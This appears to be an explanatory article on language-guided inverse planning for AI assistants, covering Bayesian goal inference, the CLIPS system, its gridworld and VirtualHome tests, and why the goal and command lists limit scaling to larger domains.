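# Why language-guided inverse planning has not scaled beyond small gridworld domains

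## Inferring a goal from words and actions

Language-guided inverse planning is a method for inferring a person's goal from their actions and words. A machine using it starts with a list of possible goals, checks how well each one would explain what the person has done and said so far, and gives each goal a probability. Researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence developed the method for assistants, such as household robots, that have to act on incomplete instructions.

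Most everyday instructions are incomplete. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Can you hold that door?" The words don't specify which door, but a listener in a corridor with two doors can tell because the person asking has just walked past one and is heading for the other. Here, "the speaker" means the person with the goal, and "the assistant" means the machine that has to infer the goal and help.

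### Bayes' rule for goals

Bayes' rule turns the listener's inference into arithmetic. The assistant begins with a prior, which is a probability for each goal before any evidence comes in. For each goal it then needs two likelihoods: how probable the speaker's actions would be if that were the true goal, and how probable the speaker's words would be. The product of prior and likelihoods is the goal's score. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the posterior, the probability of each goal once the evidence is in:

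P(g | a, u) = P(g) · P(a | g) · P(u | g) / Σ P(g′) · P(a | g′) · P(u | g′)

Here g is a goal, a the actions, u the utterance, and the sum runs over every goal g′ on the list. (In the working systems, a goal affects actions and words through a plan for reaching it, but the logic is the same.) Only the ratios between goals matter, so a sentence equally probable under every goal does not change the probabilities. A goal missing from the list can never gain any probability, whatever the speaker does.

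The prior can simply give every goal the same probability. The action likelihood is harder to specify because it requires a theory of how people behave. Inverse planning assumes that people tend to reach their goals efficiently. It computes what such a person would do for each goal and compares the result with what the speaker did. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) likens this to vision, which researchers often describe as inverse graphics because it works back from an image to the scene that produced it.

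People also dawdle and take detours, so a model that allowed only the cheapest route would reject the true goal at the first wrong turn. The usual remedy is to treat the speaker as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of an action falls exponentially with its cost:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(−β · Q(s, a′, g))

Q(s, a, g) is the total cost of reaching goal g from situation s if the speaker starts with action a, and the sum is over all actions a′ available in s. The speaker almost always takes the lowest-cost action when the parameter β is high, and chooses actions at random when β = 0.

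Suppose the speaker in the corridor can step forward or back, and each step costs 1. A forward step leads toward the door ahead, but it adds two steps to the route to the door behind, because the speaker has to undo it. With β = 1, the formula gives a forward step a probability of 0.88 if the speaker wants the door ahead and 0.12 if the speaker wants the door behind, a ratio of about seven to one. A second forward step squares the ratio. With β = 0.1, the ratio for one step is only 1.2 to one, and the assistant would have to watch ten forward steps to learn as much as it learns from one with β = 1.

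Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high, with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was at various points. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to goal B. When the dot went around the wall anyway, participants rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point where its latest moves fitted both equally well. A dot heading for B would have used the gap. The best inverse planning model, which allowed the dot to change its goal occasionally, correlated with people's ratings at 0.97. A crude rule based only on the last move reached 0.96, so planning added little in most of these mazes. The planning model's advantage came from a small set of trials like the one with the gap, where the earlier path gave information about the goal beyond what the last move showed.

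### Planners, world models and the probability of a sentence

To get the costs in the formula, the assistant needs a planner. A planner is a program that takes a description of a world, a starting state and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, ideally the cheapest one. The description is the world model. It lists the objects, the facts that can be true of them, and the actions, each with its preconditions and effects. McDermott and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, set out a standard notation for such models, the Planning Domain Definition Language, for a planning competition that year. A simplified PDDL entry for unlocking a door might look like this:

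```
(:action unlock
  :parameters   (?person ?key ?door)
  :precondition (and (has ?person ?key) (locked ?door)
                     (same-colour ?key ?door) (next-to ?person ?door))
  :effect       (and (not (locked ?door)) (not (has ?person ?key))))
```

The last line uses up the key, as happens in the puzzle world where researchers have done much of this work. A door in such a model has only the properties somebody wrote into it. If nobody specified that a chair can prop a door open, no plan will include that step, and when someone carries a chair towards a door, an inverse planner cannot infer that they want to prop it open.

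The remaining term, P(u | g), is the utterance likelihood, and here a language model comes in. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. It can also score a sentence that already exists. The assistant reads off the probability that the model gives to each token in turn and multiplies them:

P(u | c) = P(w₁ | c) · P(w₂ | c, w₁) · P(w₃ | c, w₁, w₂) · …

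The w's are the tokens of the utterance, and c is the text that the assistant places before it. In language-guided inverse planning, c contains a few examples of commands paired with ordinary English, followed by a command. A command is a formal summary of part of a plan, such as "(handover robot human key2) where (iscolor key2 blue)". The language model only computes the probability that a speaker with that command in mind would use these exact words, so it does not have to infer what the speaker wants.

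The corridor example can now be completed using both likelihoods. This version adds a third possibility, that the speaker only wants to read a noticeboard beside the door ahead. The speaker takes two steps forward and says "Can you hold that door?" The priors are equal and β is 1. The utterance likelihoods below are invented for illustration.

| Goal | Likelihood of the two steps | Likelihood of the words | Posterior, steps only | Posterior, words only | Posterior, both |
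|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the door ahead | 0.776 | 0.02 | 49.5% | 49.8% | 97.2% |
| Go through the door behind | 0.014 | 0.02 | 0.9% | 49.8% | 1.8% |
| Read the noticeboard | 0.776 | 0.0002 | 49.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The steps cannot separate the door ahead from the noticeboard, and the words cannot separate the two doors. Together they leave one serious candidate.

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, by Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, describes a very similar case. A human figure and a robot share a maze with four coloured gems, one of which the human wants. The human asks the robot, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Someone who wanted the green gem could reach it without help, and the red gem is closer to a red door, which leaves the yellow and blue gems. The request fits both, and the later movements are needed to identify blue as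 the goal. People who saw the same episode without the instruction still thought green was possible at step 20. Their judgments matched those of people who had the instruction only when the robot unlocked the door at step 30. Over 20 such episodes, the model's inferences correlated with the average human judgment at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. These figures measure agreement with human observers, who can be wrong about a goal.

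### From mazes to language models

The method grew out of work in cognitive science and artificial intelligence. In cognitive science, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, inverted a model of rational action in a simple animated world, four years before the maze experiments. Artificial intelligence researchers called the problem plan recognition, and most of their programs needed a library of known plans to match against. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), replaced the library with an unmodified planner. For each goal they ran it twice, once to find the lowest-cost plan that contained the observed actions and once to find the lowest-cost plan that did not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the odds of seeing those actions under that goal are exp(−βΔ). Their version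 from the year before had accepted a goal only if the observed actions lay on an optimal plan for it. In their example of a walker who wanders across an 11 by 11 grid towards one of six goals, that rule would have rejected all six, including the one the walker reached. The new version ranked them instead. Their tests covered between 2 and 20 candidate goals, depending on the domain. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, then put PDDL world models and planners inside a particle filter, an algorithm that tracks a limited set of weighted hypotheses and updates them as each new action arrives. They modelled people who plan only a little way ahead and can therefore fail.

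In 2023, Ying and colleagues added language to inverse planning by using Curie, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, as the utterance likelihood. Their program watched a human and a robot and inferred the pair's goal. A year later, the same group built CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), the system behind the "hold that door" example, which infers the speaker's goal and also acts to help.

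### What has not scaled

Contrary to a common claim, this approach has been tested outside the gridworld, a world made of squares like a board game. One of the two CLIPS tests used a gridworld with four possible goals, but the other used VirtualHome, a simulator of household chores, with 6 to 12 goals per scenario. In one VirtualHome problem, the speaker puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that the speaker wants three of each.

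The number of possible goals can also be large. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) had programs infer which English word someone was spelling by stacking lettered blocks, with between 145 and 807 candidate words depending on the blocks. Speed has improved as well. Zhi-Xuan's *Research Statement* (2024) reports that the action-only method handles 10 to 75 actions per second on a single processor. Based on results like these, Zhi-Xuan calls the approach scalable in a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, and cites "hundreds of possible goals".

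That fairly describes what the action-only method did, but the block-stacking task involved no language, and its world contains little besides blocks and ways to move them. The household test also resembles the gridworld. The researchers wrote its scenarios in PDDL, and the inference ran on those descriptions, with planners they had configured separately for each domain. All the tests used small symbolic worlds that somebody had modelled by hand.

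The language-guided systems of 2023 and 2024 work in small, hand-modelled symbolic worlds with at most a dozen candidate goals, and nobody has yet made the method into a general assistant for a real home or the open web. Zhi-Xuan, the method's leading developer, describes the situation similarly. The 2024 statement lists richer goals, instructions and environments for CLIPS as future work. In the grant proposal *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence* (2025), Zhi-Xuan promises a web assistant built on CLIPS, but plans to design a new language for modelling websites first. The programme is still active, and Zhi-Xuan presented it in a talk, *Engineering Rational Cooperative AI via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, which the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars posted in February 2026.

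The method has five parts, any of which could be what limits it to small domains. It needs a set of candidate goals, because the posterior can assign probability only to goals in that set. It needs a planner to work out what a person pursuing each goal would do, and the planner needs a world model that contains every object and action that might matter. The method also needs a model of the speaker, which specifies how strictly people follow their plans and which parts of a plan they put into words. Finally, it needs an utterance likelihood, which is the probability the language model assigns to the speaker's words.

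## How a language-guided inverse planner works

CLIPS combines the five parts in a model of how a speaker acts and speaks. The speaker has a goal, plans what both the speaker and the assistant should do, carries out their own share, and sometimes puts part of the plan into words. The assistant applies Bayes' rule to this model to infer the goal, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals that are still plausible.

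Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat the situation as an assistance game, in which a speaker and an assistant work towards the same goal but only the speaker knows what it is. An exact solution would require each player's strategy to be the best one given the other's. The speaker would choose words by predicting how the assistant will interpret them, and the assistant would interpret them by predicting what the speaker would choose to say. Finding such a solution is intractable in general, and people may not reason that strategically. CLIPS instead fixes a model of the speaker in advance, which leaves the assistant the easier problem of deciding what to do while uncertain about one person's goal and plan.

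### From a goal to a sentence

The gridworld in the CLIPS tests is Doors, Keys & Gems, the maze puzzle with four coloured gems from the previous section. Each key works only once, on a door of its own colour. The robot assistant cannot pick up gems, but it can fetch keys, unlock doors, and hand a key to the speaker when they are next to each other.

The goal prior gives each gem a probability of 25%. For each gem, a planner works out a joint plan for who fetches which key and who opens which door. The speaker in the model expects the assistant to play its part in this plan. Psychologists call this way of cooperating joint intentionality, and it means the assistant does not need to reason about what the speaker believes the assistant believes.

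The lowest-cost joint plan depends on how the speaker's effort is weighted against the robot's. A speaker who dislikes fetching keys might ask the robot to fetch one from across the maze, which would look wasteful if both agents' steps cost the same. To allow for this, CLIPS used four sets of action costs in the gridworld. Picking up a key always cost the speaker 5 and the robot 1, but the sets differed in how much the speaker's other actions cost and in whether unlocking a door cost the robot 1 or 5. The assistant inferred the costs together with the goal.

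The joint plan assigns a probability to each action in each situation, using the Boltzmann formula from the previous section. The assistant does not know how strictly the speaker follows the plan, so it considers 33 values of β, from 1/8 to 32, and updates their probabilities as it watches. If the speaker wanders, low values of β gain probability, and the assistant learns less about the goal from each further step.

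At any step, the speaker may also say something. The model produces the words in three stages:

1. It runs the plan forward and keeps only the salient actions, meaning those a speaker might bother to mention. The researchers chose these by hand. In the gridworld they were picking up keys, unlocking doors and handing over keys, so a speaker never asks the robot to take two steps left.
2. It picks a random handful of the salient actions, at most three in the gridworld, and turns them into a command. The command replaces the names of particular objects with descriptions, so "key2" becomes a key that is blue. It also replaces "human" and "robot" with "me" and "you".
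3. A language model turns the command into English, guided by 18 example pairs in the gridworld. One of the examples pairs a command to hand over a blue key with "Hand me the blue key."

These stages can produce vague or incomplete requests. Two plans that use different blue keys can produce the same command, so the assistant has to infer from the other evidence which key the speaker means. The random selection can also leave out things the speaker needs. In one test problem, the speaker asked for one red key but needed two to reach the red gem. CLIPS inferred the goal and picked up both keys.

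### Updating the probabilities

The assistant uses this model to infer the goal and plan from what the speaker does and says. It keeps a weight for every combination of goal and plan. After each step, it has the planner refine the costs from the new situation, then multiplies each weight by the likelihood of the speaker's latest action. If the speaker has said something, it also multiplies by the utterance likelihood. Finally, it rescales the weights so they add up to one.

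The same sentence could express several commands, so the utterance likelihood is an average over all the commands that the plan could have produced:

P(u | plan) = Σ P(u | c) · P(c | plan)

Here u is the utterance, and the sum runs over every command c. Suppose the speaker says "Can you pass me the red key?" and the plan for goal B requires the robot to hand over a red key and unlock a door. The command could mention the key, the door or both. If these three commands are equally likely, and the language model assigns the utterance a probability of 0.20 given the first, 0.01 given the second and 0.03 given the third, the utterance likelihood for B is 0.24 / 3 = 0.08.

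Suppose there are two other goals, A and C, whose plans make the sentence less likely, and the speaker has so far walked mostly towards A. The numbers are invented.

| Goal | Prior | Action likelihood | Utterance likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.0040 | 0.32 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.0080 | 0.63 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0007 | 0.05 |

From the actions alone, the assistant would give A a probability of 0.60. From the words alone, it would give B 0.67 and leave A and C tied. With both, B is twice as probable as A, because B is four times as probable as A given the words, while A is only twice as probable as B given the actions.

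Silence does not affect these probabilities because CLIPS assumes that the speaker talks with the same probability at every step, whatever the plan. In the 2023 model by Ying and colleagues, however, the speaker gave an instruction with probability 0.95 if the plan had something worth asking the robot to do and 0.05 if it did not, so a silent speaker probably needed no help.

### Why the assistant's own actions are not evidence

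The assistant should not update on its own actions, even though the joint plan predicts them, because they provide no new information about the speaker. Suppose the assistant, with the posterior above, takes a step towards a key that is useful only for B. The joint plan for B gives this step a probability of 0.8, while the plans for A and C give it 0.1 each. If the assistant counted the step as evidence, its probability for B would rise from 63% to 93%, and a second such step would raise it to 99%.

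Standing still causes a similar error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an assistant that has not yet moved could take its own inaction as a sign that the speaker's goal requires no help, which would give it a reason to keep doing nothing.

The same problem can affect any program that learns by predicting an expert's behaviour and then acts on its own predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. A program that has learned from the expert, but has not been given the prize's location, picks box 1 at random. If it then treats its own choice as the expert's, it concludes that the prize must be in box 1, although the true probability is still one half.

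The solution is to treat the program's own action as an intervention. Computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this is do(a), which means that somebody set the action from outside and it did not come about in the usual way. In the example, the expert's choice depends on where the prize is, but the program's choice doesn't, so the choice carries no information about the prize:

P(prize in box 1 | a = 1) = 1, but P(prize in box 1 | do(a = 1)) = 1/2

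CLIPS leaves the likelihood of the assistant's actions out of the update, but it still uses the speaker's responses to those actions as evidence. For example, if the assistant fetches a key and the speaker then heads for the door that the key opens, CLIPS includes the speaker's movement in the update.

The model of Ying and colleagues was an outside observer of a human and a robot. It assumed that the two were following the same plan, so the robot's movements were valid evidence of their goal. CLIPS could not simply reuse that calculation because its assistant was one of the two players.

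### Choosing what to do

To choose an action, the assistant calculates what it would cost to reach each goal after taking that action, and weights the costs by the probabilities of the goals:

a* = argmin Σ P(g) · Q(s, a, g)

Q is the same total cost as before, except that a is now the assistant's action, and argmin means the action that makes the sum smallest. The table below continues the three-goal example with invented costs.

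| Assistant's action | Cost if A | Cost if B | Cost if C | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key useful only for A | 10 | 20 | 20 | 16.8 |
| Fetch a key useful only for B | 20 | 10 | 20 | 13.7 |
| Unlock a door on the way to A and B | 12 | 12 | 20 | 12.4 |

The assistant unlocks the door, although this isn't the best action for any single goal. If later evidence raised the probability of B to 90% and left A at 8% and C at 2%, the key for B would become the better choice, with an expected cost of 11.0 against 12.2 for the door.

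In a very similar case from the gridworld tests, the speaker asked the robot to unlock a red door when there were two. CLIPS assigned the blue gem a higher probability than the green one, and Door 2 was the most efficient route to the blue gem, but opening it would have put the green gem out of reach. CLIPS chose Door 3, which led to both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with a version that picked a goal at random according to its probability and followed the plan for that goal. That version opened Door 2 in 66% of runs.

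The calculation uses the cost of reaching each goal as if the assistant will know the goal from the next step onwards. Sutton and Barto note in *Partial Observability* that this approximation, called QMDP, "cannot produce policies that act to gain information". In the example, asking "Do you want A or B?" might be worth a short delay, but QMDP would count only the delay, because it assumes the uncertainty is about to disappear. CLIPS could not ask questions anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest adding questions in future work, with a planner that looks ahead to what the assistant might learn.

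### How well it worked

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in Doors, Keys & Gems and 25 in VirtualHome. In each problem, the speaker took some actions and gave an instruction, and the assistant had to infer the goal and help. Each gridworld problem had four possible goals and one instruction, because a second instruction would have made the goal obvious. Some instructions were ambiguous, and others mentioned only part of what the speaker needed. Some also described what the speaker was about to do, as in "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?"

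The VirtualHome problems came from three household scenarios. Preparing food had 6 possible goals, while setting a table and serving drinks had 12 each. The goals for setting a table were plates alone, plates with cutlery, or plates with cutlery and bowls, for one to four people. In 10 of the 25 problems, the speaker gave more than one instruction, such as "Can you get the plates?" followed by "Bring the bowls too!"

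The researchers compared CLIPS with versions that used only the actions or only the words. They also built a literal listener, which used a language model to work out the most likely command but ignored the speaker's goal. In the gridworld, one version of the literal listener carried out the command in the most efficient way, and another picked at random from the objects that fitted the description. They also tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, and 100 people recruited online, but only in the gridworld. Each person judged 15 problems by ticking every gem that seemed a likely goal and every key or door the robot should deal with.

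The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal, and the precision and recall of its help. Precision is the share of the chosen keys, doors or household items that were right, and recall is the share of the right ones that the method chose.

| Method | Gridworld: true goal | Precision | Recall | VirtualHome: true goal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
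| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Literal listener (efficient in gridworld) | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | – | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Literal listener (random choice) | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | – | – | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – | – | – |

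A perfect score for the true goal was impossible because some problems left several goals possible even after the instruction. Guessing would have scored 0.25 in the gridworld, and the actions-only version and GPT-4V did little better. CLIPS also saved time. Gridworld plans took 1.26 times as long with the words-only version and 1.68 times as long with the actions-only version.

Across the gridworld problems, CLIPS's goal probabilities correlated with the average human rating at 0.93, and its choices of help at 0.96. The median participant's ratings correlated with the average at 0.85 for goals and 0.87 for help.

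The gap between CLIPS and the actions-only version depends heavily on when the assistant stops updating its probabilities. In the main test, the researchers stopped the updates after the speaker's last instruction, so that CLIPS had the same information as the human raters. When they let the assistant keep updating while it helped, the actions-only version's precision in the gridworld rose from 0.43 to 0.88 and its recall from 0.40 to 0.90, and its plans were only 15% longer than those of the original CLIPS. CLIPS itself reached 1.00 on both measures. In VirtualHome, continued updating reduced the extra length of the actions-only version's plans, relative to the original CLIPS, from 30% to 3%. CLIPS's own plans became 12% longer on average, because of a single problem in which the assistant and the simulated speaker kept reacting to each other without making progress.

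Much of the benefit of language in these tests therefore came from letting the assistant help sooner. The 2023 model of Ying and colleagues, which used GPT-3 to score instructions and closely matched human judgments, showed the same pattern. At the start of an episode, it gave the true goal a probability of 0.64 with the instruction and 0.25 without it. By the end, the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.98. Inferring the goal early is still valuable, since an assistant can't help much once the speaker has done most of the work.

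### The comparison with GPT-4V

GPT-4V's low score is weak evidence about language models in general. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it the rules, the instruction and the last frame of the animation that people had watched, while CLIPS received an exact symbolic description of the same maze. They took one answer from GPT-4V per problem. GPT-4V often misread the picture, referring to keys that did not exist and failing to notice which gems were behind which doors. In one problem the speaker asked for the red key, and GPT-4V concluded that the speaker wanted the red gem.

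The researchers found that its reasoning about keys and doors otherwise held together, and they thought that a good language model might do much better with a symbolic description. The test therefore cannot separate a failure to infer the goal from a failure to see the maze. (The conference version by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gives GPT-4V's recall as 0.26. They later corrected it to 0.37, which makes little difference to the comparison.)

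The model was also a preview from November 2023. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models…* (2025) reports tests of later models, including OpenAI's o3, on versions of the same puzzle. In one maze, o3 rated gems A and B about equally likely. People favoured B, because a player who wanted A would have gone for a closer key. When the rules were changed to let players reuse keys, people rated A and B equally, while the language models picked only B. The paper's own inverse planning system matched people in both cases. This is a single illustrative maze, and o3 is well behind current models.

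Zhi-Xuan writes in the 2025 thesis that CLIPS can help much more reliably than language models alone. The GPT-4V test supports that claim for one early model reading pictures of a gridworld.

### What the tests left out

The researchers wrote the test instructions themselves instead of collecting them from people trying to get something done, although they based the range of situations on communication they had observed in exploratory studies. They also wrote the examples that showed the language model how commands turn into English. Real speakers might mention things that no command could express, such as a reason for wanting the gem, or change their minds halfway through.

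The person the assistant helped was also a program. It followed a prepared plan to the true goal unless the assistant's actions made that plan impossible, in which case it switched to a new joint plan. It continued alone once the assistant's behaviour looked ten times more likely to be random than helpful. It gave no further instructions during this phase, so the assistant received no verbal feedback on its mistakes. The plan-length figures therefore measure how well CLIPS works with a partner whose planning closely matches its assumptions.

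In one gridworld problem, the speaker did not behave as expected. Their actions were a poor way of reaching the true goal, and CLIPS inferred the wrong goal and confidently gave the wrong help. The version that picked goals at random did slightly better on this problem because it sometimes picked the right one. Across all the gridworld problems, though, random picking lowered precision and recall from 0.97 to 0.91, and in VirtualHome it lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.59 and recall from 1.00 to 0.65.

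CLIPS did not have to perceive anything either. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues released code that includes a dataset for each domain, with the PDDL world model, the problems, the speaker's actions and the utterances already in symbolic form. A household robot would have to work out from camera images that someone had put down three plates, and it could be wrong.

Finally, because there were at most 12 goals and the commands were short, the assistant could list every goal and score each utterance against every command on a pruned list. This avoided random sampling errors and ensured that the true goal was always among those considered. The researchers acknowledge that this approach "breaks down once the space of possible goals, plans, and commands grows" too large.

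## Listing the possible goals and commands

CLIPS could check every goal and every command in its tests, but both lists grow quickly as a domain gets larger.

### Counting the goals

For exact inference, the assistant has to run the planner for every goal on the list. At each time step, the planner can spend up to a fixed budget working out what a speaker with that goal would do next. The total work therefore grows in proportion to

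G × B × T

where G is the number of goals, B is the planning budget per step (for example, the number of situations the planner may examine) and T is the number of steps.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give this formula in their block-stacking study and warn that it makes the problem look easier than it is. Doubling any one of the three numbers only doubles the work. But while T grows in proportion to the length of the task, G can grow exponentially with the number of objects in a room, so doubling the kinds of object in a cupboard can square the number of goals.

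The table-setting test in VirtualHome had only 12 goals because it tied the quantities together, so a table for three needed exactly three of each item. If the quantities were independent and the speaker could want from 0 to 4 each of plates, forks, knives, bowls and glasses, there would be 5⁵ combinations, or 3,124 excluding the empty table. The table below shows the computation for a 20-step episode with a planning budget of 100 per step.

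| Possible goals | G | G × B × T |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 in the VirtualHome test | 12 | 24,000 |
| Four kinds of item, 0 to 4 of each | 624 | 1.2 million |
| Five kinds of item | 3,124 | 6.2 million |
| Ten kinds of item | 9,765,624 | 19.5 billion |

Most of these goals are odd. Few people want four knives and nothing else, so a sensible prior would give that goal a very low probability. But exact inference still requires planning for it unless somebody removes it from the list, and removing odd goals can also exclude ones that people have. For example, three guests, one of whom doesn't want soup, need three plates and two bowls. That goal isn't among the 12, so CLIPS could not have inferred it.

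Each additional thing the assistant is unsure about multiplies the length of the list. In the gridworld, CLIPS planned for each combination of four gems and four sets of action costs, which made 16 planning problems. The 33 values of β needed no extra planning because the same costs serve for all of them. In VirtualHome, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoided this by using a single set of costs and loosening their assumptions about what the speaker might ask for.

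When choosing its own actions, CLIPS saved some computation by ignoring any hypothesis with a weight below 2%. That rule suits a short list, because at most 50 hypotheses can have a weight of 2% or more at once. With 3,124 equally likely goals, each would have a weight of about 0.03%, and the rule would discard them all.

### Counting the commands

The second list contains the commands that the speaker might be putting into words. CLIPS takes the salient actions in a plan and forms every combination of up to K of them. With n salient actions, the number of combinations is

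C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Choosing up to 3 of 10 actions gives 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 commands. Choosing up to 4 of 30, which is still a modest household task, gives 31,930.

The language model has to score the speaker's sentence once for each command, processing the example pairs, the command and the sentence each time. If each input is 500 tokens, interpreting one sentence with 31,930 possible commands takes about 16 million tokens. The score depends only on the command and the sentence, so the assistant can reuse it when two goals lead to the same command. But goals that involve different objects add new commands to score.

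Zhi-Xuan and colleagues shortened the list with a few rules, which they chose partly to limit the number of commands:

- In the gridworld, a command could contain at most two types of action.
- A gridworld command could not consist entirely of things the speaker would do.
- A gridworld command could not include steps that depend on each other, such as picking up a key and then handing over the same key.
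- In VirtualHome, a command could not mention the speaker's actions at all, because none of the test instructions did.

CLIPS then replaced the names of objects with descriptions and removed duplicates. This helps a great deal when objects are interchangeable, but much less when they differ, as with 30 different ingredients. Setting a table for four with plates, forks, knives and bowls involves 16 items, and there are 2,516 ways to choose one to four of them. Items of the same kind get the same description, so only 69 of the resulting commands differ, ignoring order.

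The rules also exclude things that people say. No VirtualHome command matches "I'll get the plates if you get the forks," an ordinary sentence in a kitchen. The assistant could still calculate a posterior, since a language model gives any sentence some probability under any command, but every command it considered would leave out half of what the speaker said.

Long lists can cause trouble even when there is enough computing power to process them. The list for the literal listener, a baseline for CLIPS, included every command possible in the current situation, even those that served no particular goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that, with so many commands, they needed a different language model in the gridworld, one trained on human preferences, to assign enough probability to the sensible ones.

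For larger domains, they suggest reversing the procedure. A language model would translate the sentence into a few likely commands, using a grammar that allows only valid ones, and the assistant would weigh only those. They left this for future work but have tested the same idea on goals.

### Guessing words from stacked blocks

The test was the block-stacking game Block Words. Earlier versions gave the observer 5 to 20 words to choose from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allowed any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, so there were up to 807 candidates.

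Their program, open-ended SIPS, extends sequential inverse plan search (SIPS), the particle filter from 2020. It keeps at most N candidate words in memory, with N between 2 and 50. After each move, it goes through four steps:

1. It proposes N new words by completing the partial words on the table. A simple statistical model of which letters tend to follow each other supplies the completions.
2. It plans for each new word from the start of the episode and calculates how well that word explains all the moves so far.
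3. It updates the weights of the older candidates using the latest move.
4. It draws N words at random in proportion to their weights, merges any duplicates, and discards the rest.

Suppose the player puts the letter i on top of n and k. The letter model might propose "pink". Then the player puts t on top of p. The letters on the table could still spell "pink", but a player who wanted that word would not cover the p. The planner therefore assigns the move a low probability under "pink", and the word soon drops out of the list of candidates.

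The weight of a newly proposed word g is

w(g) = P(g) · P(moves | g) / Q(g)

where Q(g) is the probability that the letter model proposes g. Dividing by Q(g) corrects for the fact that the letter model suggests some words more readily than others. Suppose two words have the same prior and explain the moves equally well, but the letter model proposes the first 10% of the time and the second 1% of the time. The second word gets ten times the weight whenever it does come up, so over many runs the two balance out. In a single run with two candidates, however, the second word usually doesn't come up at all.

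The researchers compared the program with exact inference over all the words and with the letter model alone. They ran everything on a laptop and planned with either a quick search or a more thorough one.

| Method | Candidates kept | Seconds per move | Average probability of the true word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, quick search | All | 7.31 | 0.153 |
| Exact inference, thorough search | All | 37.95 | 0.186 |
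| Open-ended SIPS, quick search | 2 | 0.08 | 0.177 |
| Open-ended SIPS, quick search | 20 | 0.44 | 0.173 |
| Open-ended SIPS, thorough search | 20 | 2.14 | 0.204 |
| Letter model alone | 20 | 0.001 | 0.147 |

The probabilities are low partly because many words fit the first few moves. With two candidates and the quick search, open-ended SIPS was about 90 times as fast as exact inference and slightly more accurate on average. The approximation was probably more accurate because its early guesses favor words that complete the first letters stacked, while exact inference spreads its probability more widely. Favoring those words helps whenever the stacked letters do belong to the word.

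However, results varied widely between runs when there were few candidates. The probability of the true word had a standard deviation of 0.218 with two candidates, which is larger than the average, and 0.069 with 20. An assistant that has to be right the first time would need 20 candidates, which still took less than half a second per move.

The program's guesses were also more like people's. One hundred people each played half of the 16 scenarios and typed as many guesses as they liked. The researchers measured the overlap between people's guesses and each method's on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The best version of open-ended SIPS, which kept only two candidates, scored 0.35, compared with 0.31 for exact inference. Two random halves of the participants had an overlap of 0.44. In scenarios where an obvious completion made no sense as a plan, both people and the program did considerably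 better than the letter model alone. For example, when the player put m on top of f, the move counted against "make" and "fake" and in favour of "take".

People and the program also failed in the same way. In one scenario, the word was "chump", but the moves made "jump" and "hump" look likely. Most people did not think of "chump" until the last move, and the program with two candidates rarely proposed it earlier either. Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability two moves before the end, because the word was on its list from the start.

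Block Words suits this method unusually well. A half-built tower is a half-spelled word, a dictionary contains all the possible goals, and word frequencies show which are common. But the researchers still had to write rules for choosing which tower to complete. The best rule gave first priority to the tower the player had just added to, and second priority to any block the player seemed to be digging out. With two candidates, replacing this rule with one that completed a tower chosen at random lowered the probability of the true word by a quarter.

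No ready-made list covers the possible goals in a kitchen the way a dictionary covers the possible words in a spelling task. To propose "make tea" when somebody boils a kettle, a program needs to know which activities go together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues planned to get that knowledge from language models.

### Language models as proposers of goals

Other researchers have used language models to propose goals directly. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 20 hypotheses about a person's food preferences. For each hypothesis, the language model estimated how likely the person would be to take each available action, and an ordinary program applied Bayes' rule to the estimates.

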